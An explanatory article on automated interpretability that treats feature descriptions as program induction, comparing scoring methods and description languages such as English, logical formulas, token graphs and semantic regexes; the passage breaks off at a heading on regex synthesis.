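# Automated interpretability as program induction from activation examples

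## Describing a feature as a program that fits examples

Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe what makes an internal part of a neural network respond. Researchers want such descriptions because a model's outputs may not show how it arrived at them. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) lists biased rules of thumb and deception as problems that a reader of outputs might miss. A large model has far too many parts for people to inspect one by one, so the work is usually automated. Software collects texts that one part responds to, and a language model reads them and writes a short description of what they have in common. The description also covers texts that nobody has tried yet, and it can be wrong about those. This kind of problem is called program induction in computer science, the search for a program that reproduces given pairs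 of inputs and outputs and keeps working on new inputs. Here the input is a text, the output is yes or no for whether the part responds, and the description serves as the program.

Neuronpedia, a public website of machine-written labels, described feature 24625 in layer 23 of the model Qwen3-4b as responding to English negative contractions in "n't". *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a system that tests descriptions on newly written texts, gave the model sentences containing "won't" and "don't", and the feature stayed at zero. It did respond to "can't", and the revised label describes it as a detector of the "'t" that follows "can", with moderate values and occasional spillover. If every example text contains "can't", the examples fit both labels equally well.

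### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in the case above, "can" and "'t" are separate tokens. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, its internal state at that point. Researchers first tried to interpret these states by looking at single neurons, the units that compute the numbers. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews one explanation, the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more concepts than its state has dimensions if only a few of them occur at a time.

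A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a small network that rewrites the internal state *h* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. With the symbols renamed, the version that Han and colleagues describe computes

z = ReLU(W(h − a) + b)  and  ĥ = Vz + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *z* is much longer than *h*, and ĥ is the reconstruction of *h*. Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the offsets a, b and c to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of *z* and pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Other versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest entries. Each entry of *z* is a feature, a quantity that takes a value on every token, usually zero. A transcoder has the same form, but its output has to match the activations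 of the next layer. Feature 24625 comes from a transcoder.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with SAEs of about 16,000 and 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9b, among others. Fewer than 60 features were nonzero on a given token. The training objective does not include meaning, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, and it may not match a human idea. Sharkey and colleagues note that the field still has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and some researchers prefer the neutral word "latent" for a dictionary entry. As recently as September 2026, *From Input to Output* listed reliable interpretation of SAE features as an open problem.

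### From activating texts to a scored description

The standard pipeline began with neurons. In a 2023 OpenAI paper, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the steps. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 on which a given neuron responded most strongly. GPT-4, as explainer, read these texts with the neuron's value at each token and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, as simulator, saw only the explanation and predicted the neuron's value at each token of some evaluation texts. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

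Delphi, EleutherAI's open-source library, applies the same scheme to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne call it "the current standard" for labelling SAE features. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced it, first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature was nonzero. For each feature, they then drew 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. They gave these examples to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, with the activating tokens between markers and their strengths listed underneath, and instructed it to state the common pattern concisely. This stage cost about $200 per million features.

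The first step already limits what anyone can learn, because a feature can look dead, or simpler than it is, if the corpus contains too few texts that activate it. In the 131,000-feature dictionary, 15% of features on average never activated in the 10 million tokens, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With texts closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 1% and 15%.

The explainer in this pipeline is also limited because it receives only activating texts. The unmarked tokens in each text give some evidence of where the feature is inactive, but the explainer never receives a whole text on which the feature fails to activate, such as a sentence with "don't" for feature 24625. Delphi has since added an optional remedy. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the library's documentation, describes a "contrastive" explainer whose prompt also includes non-activating texts,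 chosen for their similarity in meaning to the activating ones.

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the basic pipeline's descriptions of the first 50 features in one SAE for Gemma-2-2B and rejected 19 of them (38%). They classed seven as failures of sensitivity, meaning the descriptions were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described input patterns although the feature seemed to be about what the model would write next. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too wordy. The 38% is a rough guide to how often the pipeline fails, because the investigators used their own criteria and sampled one layer of one model.

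### Detection, fuzzing and generation

Simulation requires predicting a number for every token, which takes a lot of compute, and it is usually scored on a few texts dominated by strong activations. Paulo and colleagues proposed treating a description as a binary classifier instead. They argue that an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so most of what there is to predict about it is whether it activates. In the scoring methods based on this view, a second language model, the scorer, applies the description to texts that the explainer has not seen.

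In detection, the scorer receives the description and a few shuffled texts, and predicts whether the feature activates anywhere in each one. In a July 2024 post on an early version of the library, EleutherAI used 50 activating texts per feature, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random non-activating texts. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. In their tests, a description taken from another feature scores about 0.51, which is what guessing would give.

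In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and has to say which texts have the marks on the tokens that activate the feature. Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree sharply. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", often in a formal tone. This description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. A reader can use it to recognize the right word, such as "is", once the word is marked, but not to tell which sentences are the ones where that word activates the feature.

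For the generation score, a language model writes new texts to fit the description, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature. EleutherAI asked for ten texts per description and found that a significant fraction of descriptions did not lead to activating texts. Han and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a sentence only if its highest activation exceeds half the maximum in the ten strongest examples. The generation score is good at detecting descriptions that are too broad, because some of the new texts won't activate the feature, but it almost never detects descriptions that are too narrow. For example, if a feature responded to every contraction ending in "n't" and the description mentioned only "can't", every sentence written from the description would activate the feature.

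These scores are useful on average but unreliable for single features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) held the models and SAEs fixed and varied the evaluation. Their main measure was the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and they treat anything under 0.5 as poor. When they changed only the random sample of activating examples, that share was 0.18 for detection on one model and 0.07 on the other. Rewording the descriptions affected detection little (0.82 and 0.93) but fuzzing a great deal (0.24 and 0.27). Paulo and colleagues had found that fuzzing was the closest of their scores to human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.59 for detection. Both findings can be true, because a score may follow human opinion across a set of 81 descriptions and still change when one of them is reworded.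 But the later result is a good reason not to rely on fuzzing alone.

### The problem stated exactly

An invented example makes the task concrete; no real feature stands behind it, though it borrows its theme from feature 24625. Suppose that a feature activates on these three texts:

- "I can't go"
- "You can't stay"
- "We can't see"

and does not activate on these two:

- "The river is long"
- "She bought bread"

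At least six descriptions give the right answer on all five. The text contains:

1. the word "can't";
2. any contraction in "n't";
3. any negated auxiliary verb, contracted or not;
4. an apostrophe;
5. a pronoun followed by a contracted verb;
6. a word beginning with "can".

To state the general problem, let *X* be the set of all texts, and let *f*(*x*) be the highest value that the feature takes on any token of the text *x*. Fix a threshold θ. The activating texts form the set

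A = {x in X : f(x) > θ}.

The explainer receives a finite sample *P* of texts from A and perhaps a finite sample *N* of texts from outside it. It chooses from a set of descriptions called the description language *L*, or the hypothesis class in learning theory. Each description *d* in *L* has an extension E(d), the set of texts that activate the feature according to *d*. A description is consistent if E(d) includes every text in *P* and no text in *N*. All six descriptions above are consistent, so they belong to what learning theory calls the version space. Consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because the goal is a description whose extension equals A, or comes as close to it as possible on the texts that matter.

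Nobody can check equality over all texts, so the comparison has to use a test set. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) state the claim this way for neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. A description denotes a set of strings, and it explains a neuron on a test set if the neuron's value is above 0 on exactly the test texts that belong to that set of strings.

The correct description of a feature depends on the threshold θ. Huang and colleagues use θ = 0, while the generation score of Han and colleagues uses half the observed maximum. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that a feature's strongest activations often look clean and suggest one coherent pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. A description can therefore match A closely at a high threshold and miss most of it at zero, and two people may disagree about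 what a feature means only because they chose different values of θ.

### Too broad, too narrow, or partly overlapping

The six descriptions agree on the five texts above and come apart on others:

| Description | "I won't go" | "I cannot go" | "The dog can't swim" | "Ann's book fell" | "The candles burn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. the word "can't" | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 2. contraction in "n't" | yes | no | yes | no | no |
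| 3. negated auxiliary | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4. apostrophe | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 5. pronoun, then contracted verb | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 6. word beginning with "can" | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Suppose the feature responds only to "can't". Descriptions 2, 3, 4 and 6 are then too broad, because each covers every activating text and some that do not activate. Description 5 covers some activating texts, but it wrongly includes "I won't go" and leaves out "The dog can't swim". If the feature instead responded to every contraction in "n't", description 2 would be exact and description 1 would be too narrow. Readers therefore can't tell from a description's wording alone whether it is too broad or too narrow, because that depends on the feature.

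Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of the texts covered by the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of the activating texts that the description covers. A description that is only too broad has perfect recall but lower precision, while one that is only too narrow has perfect precision but lower recall. EleutherAI illustrates both errors with a feature for the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Bills and colleagues, who introduced the pipeline, credit their coauthor Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that explanations were overly broad.

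The choice of examples can make a description too narrow or too vague. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from the strongest activations with descriptions written from the whole range. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a description about buffers, things that separate or protect. The whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and a description that covered them raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples produced a description about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the whole range produced a vague one about words near prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Sampling more widely helps when the weak activations are part of the pattern, but hurts when they obscure it.

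Excess breadth is the harder error to catch, as Huang and colleagues show with a short calculation. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description says "2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten texts, the five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. The strongest five all contain "2000", so the test can reveal the mistake only if "2001" appears in the random five. If a fraction p of the texts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5%. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although its precision is 0.50 on a test set with equal numbers of both years. In the invented example, "The river is long" and "She bought bread" are weak evidence for the same reason, since hardly any plausible description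 would have covered them.

Huang and colleagues tested for both kinds of error and found that the best explanations did badly. They took 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model write sentences around words that the explanation covers, and they searched a large corpus for other strings on which the neuron activated. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. Among these neurons, higher simulation scores did not go with better results (the correlation was −0.1), but this is weaker evidence than the low precision and recall, because choosing only neurons with high scores leaves little room for a correlation to appear.

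All of these measures assume that it is clear which texts a description covers, but in English it often isn't. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues decided that it does, and remarked that explanations "often need their own explanations". In the standard pipeline, the scorer interprets the description anew for each text, so a low score may come from a wrong description or from an unexpected reading of a good one. Parkhamchuk and Payne encountered this problem with a feature that Delphi described as the phrase "so far". After testing more texts, a human expert expanded the description to include "thus far" and "to date". The short version scored 97.5% on detection and the expert's scored 59%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' descriptions to be better.

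## Languages for writing feature descriptions

Researchers have written feature descriptions in English, logical formulas, graphs of tokens, and a notation modelled on regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use to find strings in a text. These languages differ in what they can express, in whether a description applies to a fixed set of inputs, and in who or what has to interpret it. A language that can only list tokens leaves nothing to interpret, but it can describe "names of colors" only by listing every one. An English description can use just those three words, but whoever or whatever interprets them has to decide whether "transparent" is a color.

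### What English leaves open

Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of GPT-4's explanations of neurons and also examined how the explanations were worded. The explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could include question marks, or the word "specifically" could exclude them. Explanations of this form mention a set and one of its subsets, and a reader can't tell which one is meant. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly ambiguous. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" could mean words that begin with those two letters, or it could include other negative prefixes such as "un" and "non". People can ask a speaker what an unclear phrase meant, but the standard pipeline has no such step.

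Huang and colleagues see some value in this vagueness, because a small vocabulary can describe many things when readers use context to work out what words mean more precisely. They considered limiting explainers to a less ambiguous part of English, but readers would then need training to understand the descriptions correctly. In that case, they suggest, an existing formalism such as a programming language might be better.

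A milder remedy is to keep English but limit the description's length and specify which model interprets it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does this for sets of single tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 received 30 tokens inside a set and 30 outside it, and wrote a rule of at most 20 words, such as "starts with b". The outside tokens resembled the inside ones in length and frequency, so a rule could not succeed on those traits alone. In a separate query, the model received the rule without the example tokens and picked the held-out tokens that satisfy it. This gives the rule an extension of sorts, namely the tokens this model picks given this prompt. The measured accuracy still favors broad rules, because the held-out samples contain a fixed number of tokens from each group instead of the true proportions.

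### Logical formulas over labelled concepts

Formal descriptions of neurons are older than descriptions written by language models. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described the neurons of an image classifier with logical formulas. They built on NetDissect, a method that gives each neuron the single best-matching concept from a labelled dataset. Annotations in the dataset mark which pixels show each of 1,105 concepts, such as water, a river or the color blue. Mu and Andreas combined these concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and they describe the task as a problem of inductive program synthesis. Their procedure has three steps:

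1. Run the images through the network and mark the pixels where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%.
2. Score every single concept by its overlap with the marked pixels, and keep the best ones.
3. Extend each formula that was kept with one more concept, score the new formulas, and keep the best ten. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

The third step is a beam search, which follows a fixed number of promising candidates and drops the rest. The score is intersection over union (IoU). If A is the set of pixels where the neuron is active and E(d) is the set of pixels that the formula d covers, then

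IoU = |A ∩ E(d)| / |A ∪ E(d)|.

It is high only if precision and recall are both high, since 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognize scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas helped little more. NetDissect labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, shows that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The overlap is still poor. If precision and recall were equal, an IoU of 0.099 would put both at about 0.18.

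The formulas were more useful for distinguishing kinds of neurons. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic. Among the 88 meaningful units, 50 responded to concepts with an obvious connection, such as kinds of towers. Ten were specialists with formulas like (water OR river) AND NOT blue. The other 28 each responded to concepts that share a visual pattern the dataset has no word for. One of these, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", appears to detect vertical rails.

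That case shows the main limit of the language, which is that a formula can only use concepts somebody has labelled and is undefined on unlabelled images. Within the dataset, the annotations already settle what counts as a cradle, so a formula has a fixed extension and software can check it without any judgment.

Mu and Andreas also tried the method on text, with a network that reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The basic concepts were the presence of a part of speech or one of the 2,000 most common words in the first or second sentence, and the degree of word overlap between the sentences. They added an operator called NEIGHBORS, which expands a word to the five words closest to it in a standard set of word vectors. This mechanically approximates "words with similar meanings", and the list for each word is fixed. The formulas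 revealed some crude rules. One neuron activated when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it favored the answer "contradiction".

In the same experiment, a high IoU did not guarantee a clear explanation. Unit 473 scores 0.586, far above the 0.12 to 0.24 of the neurons that Mu and Andreas could interpret, but they class it as unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Nearly every sentence contains a noun, so a formula this broad will overlap well with any neuron that is active most of the time.

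*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the method beyond the top 0.5% of activations. It used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges, then searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. A quick estimate of the IoU let the search skip most candidates, so it computed the exact IoU for an average of 129 formulas per neuron instead of 39,656. This cut the time from about an hour to under two minutes.

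The mean IoU over the five ranges was 0.15, against 0.08 for the original method with formulas of the same length. This gain comes mostly from the weakest activations, where the IoU was 0.27, compared with 0.09 in the strongest range. The formulas for weak activations were often unions of colors such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks. They call these default labels, and found them in 93% of the lowest ranges they examined in ResNet-18. The best scores therefore went to descriptions that contain almost no information about what the neuron has learned. The share of neurons judged polysemantic also rose, from 31% in the highest range to about 85% over all ranges, although they caution that this judgment is subjective.

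Some bad formulas result from the search rather than the language. With 1,105 concepts and three connectives, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, and beam search evaluates only a tiny fraction of them. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. When the labelled concepts overlapped in the images, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search did not have the highest possible IoU.

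In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), the same two researchers removed the restriction to a closed vocabulary by replacing the human annotations with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that show any concept a user names. The formulas overlapped with the neurons about as well as before. The mean IoU was 0.212 in the lowest activation range, against 0.219 with human labels, and 0.079 in the highest, against 0.070. A user can now add "vertical rails" to the vocabulary, but the segmentation model determines what counts as a vertical rail.

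### Graphs and rules made of tokens

For language models, the most literal kind of description is a pattern of tokens. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) builds such patterns automatically. Suppose a neuron responds to "can't", and one of the texts that activate it most strongly is "Sorry, but I can't go". The method finds the token with the highest activation, here "'t", and removes all the other text. It then restores the preceding tokens one at a time, from right to left, until the activation reaches half its original value. In this case, "can't" may be enough.

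Next, the method replaces each remaining token with a meaningless filler and measures how far the activation falls, to find which tokens matter. DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, proposes substitutes for the important tokens before the last one. The method runs the resulting texts through the network and keeps those whose activation is at least half the original. In the invented example, if DistilBERT proposes "won" in place of "can", the neuron's response to "won't" is evidence for or against the first two descriptions. The method then arranges the remaining sequences in a tree that starts from the activating token and branches into the contexts required for activation, with wildcards for tokens that don't matter.

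Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer, which took about 48 hours on a single graphics card. They picked a model whose design discourages polysemantic neurons. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, built the graph from ten of them, and used the other ten to test whether the graph predicted the tokens on which the neuron exceeded half its maximum activation. They compared the graphs with two lookup tables. One stores every token that activated the neuron and ignores context, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

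| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Single tokens | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Tokens with five-token context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The lookup tables are close to the extremes of too broad and too narrow, and the graphs find a better balance. The graphs get worse in later layers because neurons there respond to more abstract concepts, which can appear as many different tokens in long contexts. A graph that contains "red" and "blue" does not cover "green" unless one of the example texts or substitutes included it. Foote and colleagues propose matching by meaning as future work. Their figures may also overstate how well the method works, since all the test texts were among those that activated the neuron most strongly, and ordinary text could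 contain many more false matches.

A token graph specifies exactly which text it matches, and software can find those matches with little compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied an improved version of Neuron to Graph to SAE features for this reason. Measuring the precision of an English description was too expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator, while a token pattern needs only a text search. The results varied widely between features. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another had 0.06 and 0.05. Gao and colleagues concluded that the method captures only very simple patterns.

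Token rules can also state what must be absent. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived rules from the model's weights rather than from examples. They studied features in GPT-2 small's attention layers, which move information from one token to another. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes the output "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. They also found a few counting rules, in which the result depends on which of two patterns is more frequent.

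About 100 promoting rules describe most of these features well, though features in later layers need more rules, and the rules fit them less closely. Suppressing rules were abundant even in the first layer. An explainer given only activating texts will have trouble finding them, because the feature stays at zero on the texts that would reveal them. A list of 100 rules is also hard for a person to take in. Outside the first layer, the rules refer to other features instead of tokens, so those features still have to be described.

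### Semantic regexes

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a language that lies between token patterns and English. They read through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added a component whenever a recurring pattern called for one, until they could describe every feature they had examined. The language has three basic components:

- A symbol matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches "color".
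- A lexeme matches the forms of a word. `[:lexeme color:]` matches "colors", "colored" and "coloring".
- A field matches words that are related in meaning. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

There are four ways to refine or combine them:

- A context limits a pattern to texts on some topic. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".
- A sequence puts one pattern directly after another. `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches a time followed by "p.m."
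- A vertical bar separates alternatives, as in `[:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]`.
- A question mark makes a part optional. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

In this notation, description 1 of the invented example, the word "can't", becomes `[:symbol can't:]`. Description 2, any contraction ending in "n't", becomes `[:symbol n't:]`, since a symbol may be part of a word. Description 6 is harder to express because the notation has no mark for the beginning of a word, so `[:symbol can:]` might also match "scandal". It also has no NOT operator, so the rule about Montreal would have to go into the free text of a context or a field.

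Boggust and colleagues tested the language on 100 features per layer from three sets of SAE features, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote and evaluated all the descriptions. They compared semantic regexes with two methods that produce English descriptions. Max-acts follows Paulo and colleagues and shows the explainer 20 texts with the activating tokens marked. Token-act-pair follows the original OpenAI method and shows five texts with a number for each token. The explainer for semantic regexes received ten marked texts and a short definition of the notation. Each table cell gives the mean scores for GPT-2, then the smaller Gemma dictionary, then the larger one. Clarity, which resembles the generation score, compares the feature's activations on texts written from the description with those on random texts.

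| Method | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic regexes | 0.68, 0.57, 0.47 | 0.81, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.79 |
| English, max-acts | 0.70, 0.59, 0.45 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.85 | 0.88, 0.86, 0.85 |
| English, token-act-pair | 0.45, 0.34, 0.25 | 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.77 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are on par with natural language. The table supports this for clarity, where semantic regexes match the better English method and easily beat the other. But they are moderately less accurate than max-acts, which leads by 0.05 to 0.09 on detection and fuzzing and by 0.12 to 0.19 on purity, a measure of how well the evaluator's judgments separate activating texts from random ones.

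The gap has at least two possible explanations. The semantic regexes may be narrower, and every measure except clarity penalizes narrow descriptions. Or the evaluator may misread a notation it has just learned from a few examples, and Boggust and colleagues did see such errors. They repeated the test on 520 GPT-2 features with a stronger model, GPT-4o, as both writer and evaluator. The gap to max-acts shrank only from 0.05 to 0.04 on detection and from 0.13 to 0.12 on purity, so misreading by a weak model is probably not the whole explanation.

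Semantic regexes have clearer advantages in length and consistency. The median semantic regex has 41 characters, against 139 for max-acts descriptions and 55 for token-act-pair descriptions. For one feature, the max-acts description is a long sentence about years, times and numeric references, while the semantic regex is `[:symbol 54:]`. To measure consistency, Boggust and colleagues drew five random samples of activating texts for each of several GPT-2 features and wrote a description from each sample. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, token-act-pair descriptions 12.2% of the time, and max-acts descriptions never.

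Some of this difference follows from the measure. Two English sentences can differ in wording and still describe the same set of inputs, and a short description has fewer places to differ. Identical wording is still useful because it lets software find duplicate features by comparing strings. For example, two features from different layers of Gemma both respond to "Advertisement". Their English labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", while both semantic regexes were `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. The notation does not guarantee identical descriptions, since many valid patterns can describe the same feature.

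Structured descriptions also let researchers compare whole layers. Boggust and colleagues wrote semantic regexes for 1,000 features in every layer and counted the components in each. The average number rises with depth. Descriptions with a single component become rarer, fields increasingly replace lexemes, and sequences and alternatives become more common. This agrees with Foote and colleagues' finding that token graphs fail more often in later layers. The count is only a rough measure of complexity, because `[:field human rights legislation:]` and `[:symbol on:]` each count as one component.

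### The study with human readers

Boggust and colleagues also gave descriptions to 24 AI practitioners from their own organization. Each participant read six descriptions, three in English from max-acts and three semantic regexes. For each description, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's highest activation on the three phrases minus its activation on the near miss. On 9 of the 12 features, participants did at least as well with the semantic regex as with the English description.

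Extra detail in the English descriptions misled some participants. One feature activated on variants of "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. Relying on this detail, one participant offered, as a near miss, a sentence about somebody who doesn't know what "expected to" means, but it activated the feature strongly. Participants who read the semantic regex `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` didn't make this mistake. For the "p.m." feature, everyone who read the semantic regex included "p.m." in their phrases, while one reader of the English description took it to mean any time in the evening.

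On two features, English descriptions were substantially better. The semantic regexes were accurate, but they were so terse that participants wrote phrases that activated the features only weakly. One of these features responds to days of the week inside full sentences. Many participants who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote only "Monday", which activated the feature slightly. The English description mentioned specific events, which prompted longer phrases that activated the feature much more strongly.

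The participants needed only a short introduction and one example, and they asked more questions about the English descriptions than about the notation. This is some evidence against Huang and colleagues' worry that formal descriptions require special training, though people who work with language models may find such a notation easier than most people would. The study was also small, with about six readers per feature in each language. The researchers selected features that had accurate descriptions in both languages, so the result applies to the format of good descriptions, not to the typical output of either method.

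### How much ambiguity a notation removes

Semantic regexes remove one kind of ambiguity. For the punctuation neuron that Huang and colleagues discuss, an explainer would have to choose between `[:symbol .:]` and `[:field sentence-ending punctuation:]`, because the notation has no equivalent of "specifically". The notation also makes the order of the parts explicit. But the words inside the brackets are still English, and some are more ambiguous than others.

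Symbols are the least ambiguous, although the definition does not specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit". With lexemes, a reader has to decide whether "colorful" is a form of "color". Fields are much more ambiguous. The instructions to the explainer define a field as a phrase and its "semantic variants", but the variants in the examples relate to their phrases in different ways. For "run" they are near-synonyms such as "jog", while for "color" they are members of the category, such as "red".

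Boggust and colleagues report that a feature that activates on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift got the description `[:field musician:]`, which wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate it strongly. They suggest extending the language with forms like `[:field musician.name:]`, which would exclude "guitarist", though a larger language tends to need more examples. Somebody would still have to decide whether an actor who once released an album is a musician.

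A field therefore has no fixed extension until somebody chooses a reader. If M is a particular model with a particular prompt, the description d has the extension

E_M(d) = {x in X : M answers yes when it is given d and x}.

An English sentence has an extension in the same sense. A notation is less ambiguous than English if E_M(d) changes less when M changes. This could be tested directly by giving the same descriptions to several readers and counting the texts on which they disagree. The 33.6% figure does not measure this, because it concerns agreement among descriptions written from different samples. The "p.m." case is relevant, but it is a single feature.

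Even a fixed reader can give wrong answers. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) compares GPT-5-chat's labels for persuasion strategies in texts with experts' labels. The model's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.80, and its agreement with the experts beyond chance was 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Persuasion strategies such as emotional appeals are harder to recognize than colors, so these results are only a rough guide to how well a model would apply a typical field.

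| Language | What it can express | Extension | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | almost any pattern | depends on the reader | a person or a language model |
| Formulas over labelled concepts | combinations of concepts in the dataset | fixed on the labelled data | software, after annotation |
| Token graphs | specific tokens in specific contexts | fixed on all texts | software |
| Semantic regexes | strings, word forms, topics and categories | nearly fixed for symbols, open for fields and contexts | a person or a language model |

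Different parts of a description can have different interpreters. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to decide which strings an explanation covers, and when they checked the resulting sentences by hand, more than 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because the model receives tokens rather than individual letters, so they used a program with regular expressions for those cases. The system in *Accelerating Social Science Research* similarly uses code for punctuation and dates and a language model for tone and sarcasm.

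Software could apply all six descriptions in the "can't" example. Four concern only spelling and punctuation, and the other two need lists of pronouns and auxiliary verbs, which are short enough to write out in full, for instance in a Python program. There is no complete list of musicians' names, so a description of the Taylor Swift feature either misses some musicians or relies on a reader's judgment.

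## Searching for a description that fits: regular expressions and logic rules

If software can apply a description to any text, it can try descriptions until it finds one that fits the examples. Researchers in two fields of computer science worked on such searches for decades before large language models. In one field, they search for regular expressions, which describe strings of characters. In the other, inductive logic programming, they search for rules about objects and the relations between them, and the objects can be the words of a text. Both kinds of search start from positive examples, which the description must cover, and negative examples, which it must exclude. For a feature, these are the activating and non-activating texts.

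### Regular expressions

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that matches some strings and not others. Lee, So and Oh (2016), in *Synthesizing Regular Expressions from Examples for Introductory Automata Assignments*, use the textbook definition, which starts from three basic patterns. A single character matches itself, ε matches the empty string, and ∅ matches no string at all. Larger patterns come from smaller ones in three ways:

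- `d + e` matches every string that `d` or `e` matches.
- `de` matches a string that `d` matches followed by a string that `e` matches.
- `e*` matches any number of strings in a row, including none, if `e` matches each of them.

For example, `can't` matches only that word, while `(ca + wo)n't` matches "can't" and "won't". A dot stands for any single character, so `.*` matches every string.

The extension of a regex is the set of strings that it matches from beginning to end. A regex that fits the examples but is useless as a description is easy to find. Kim, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReSyn* that joining all the positive strings with the union operator + gives a regex that matches only those strings. Synthesis programs therefore look for a short regex that fits.

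### How AlphaRegex searches

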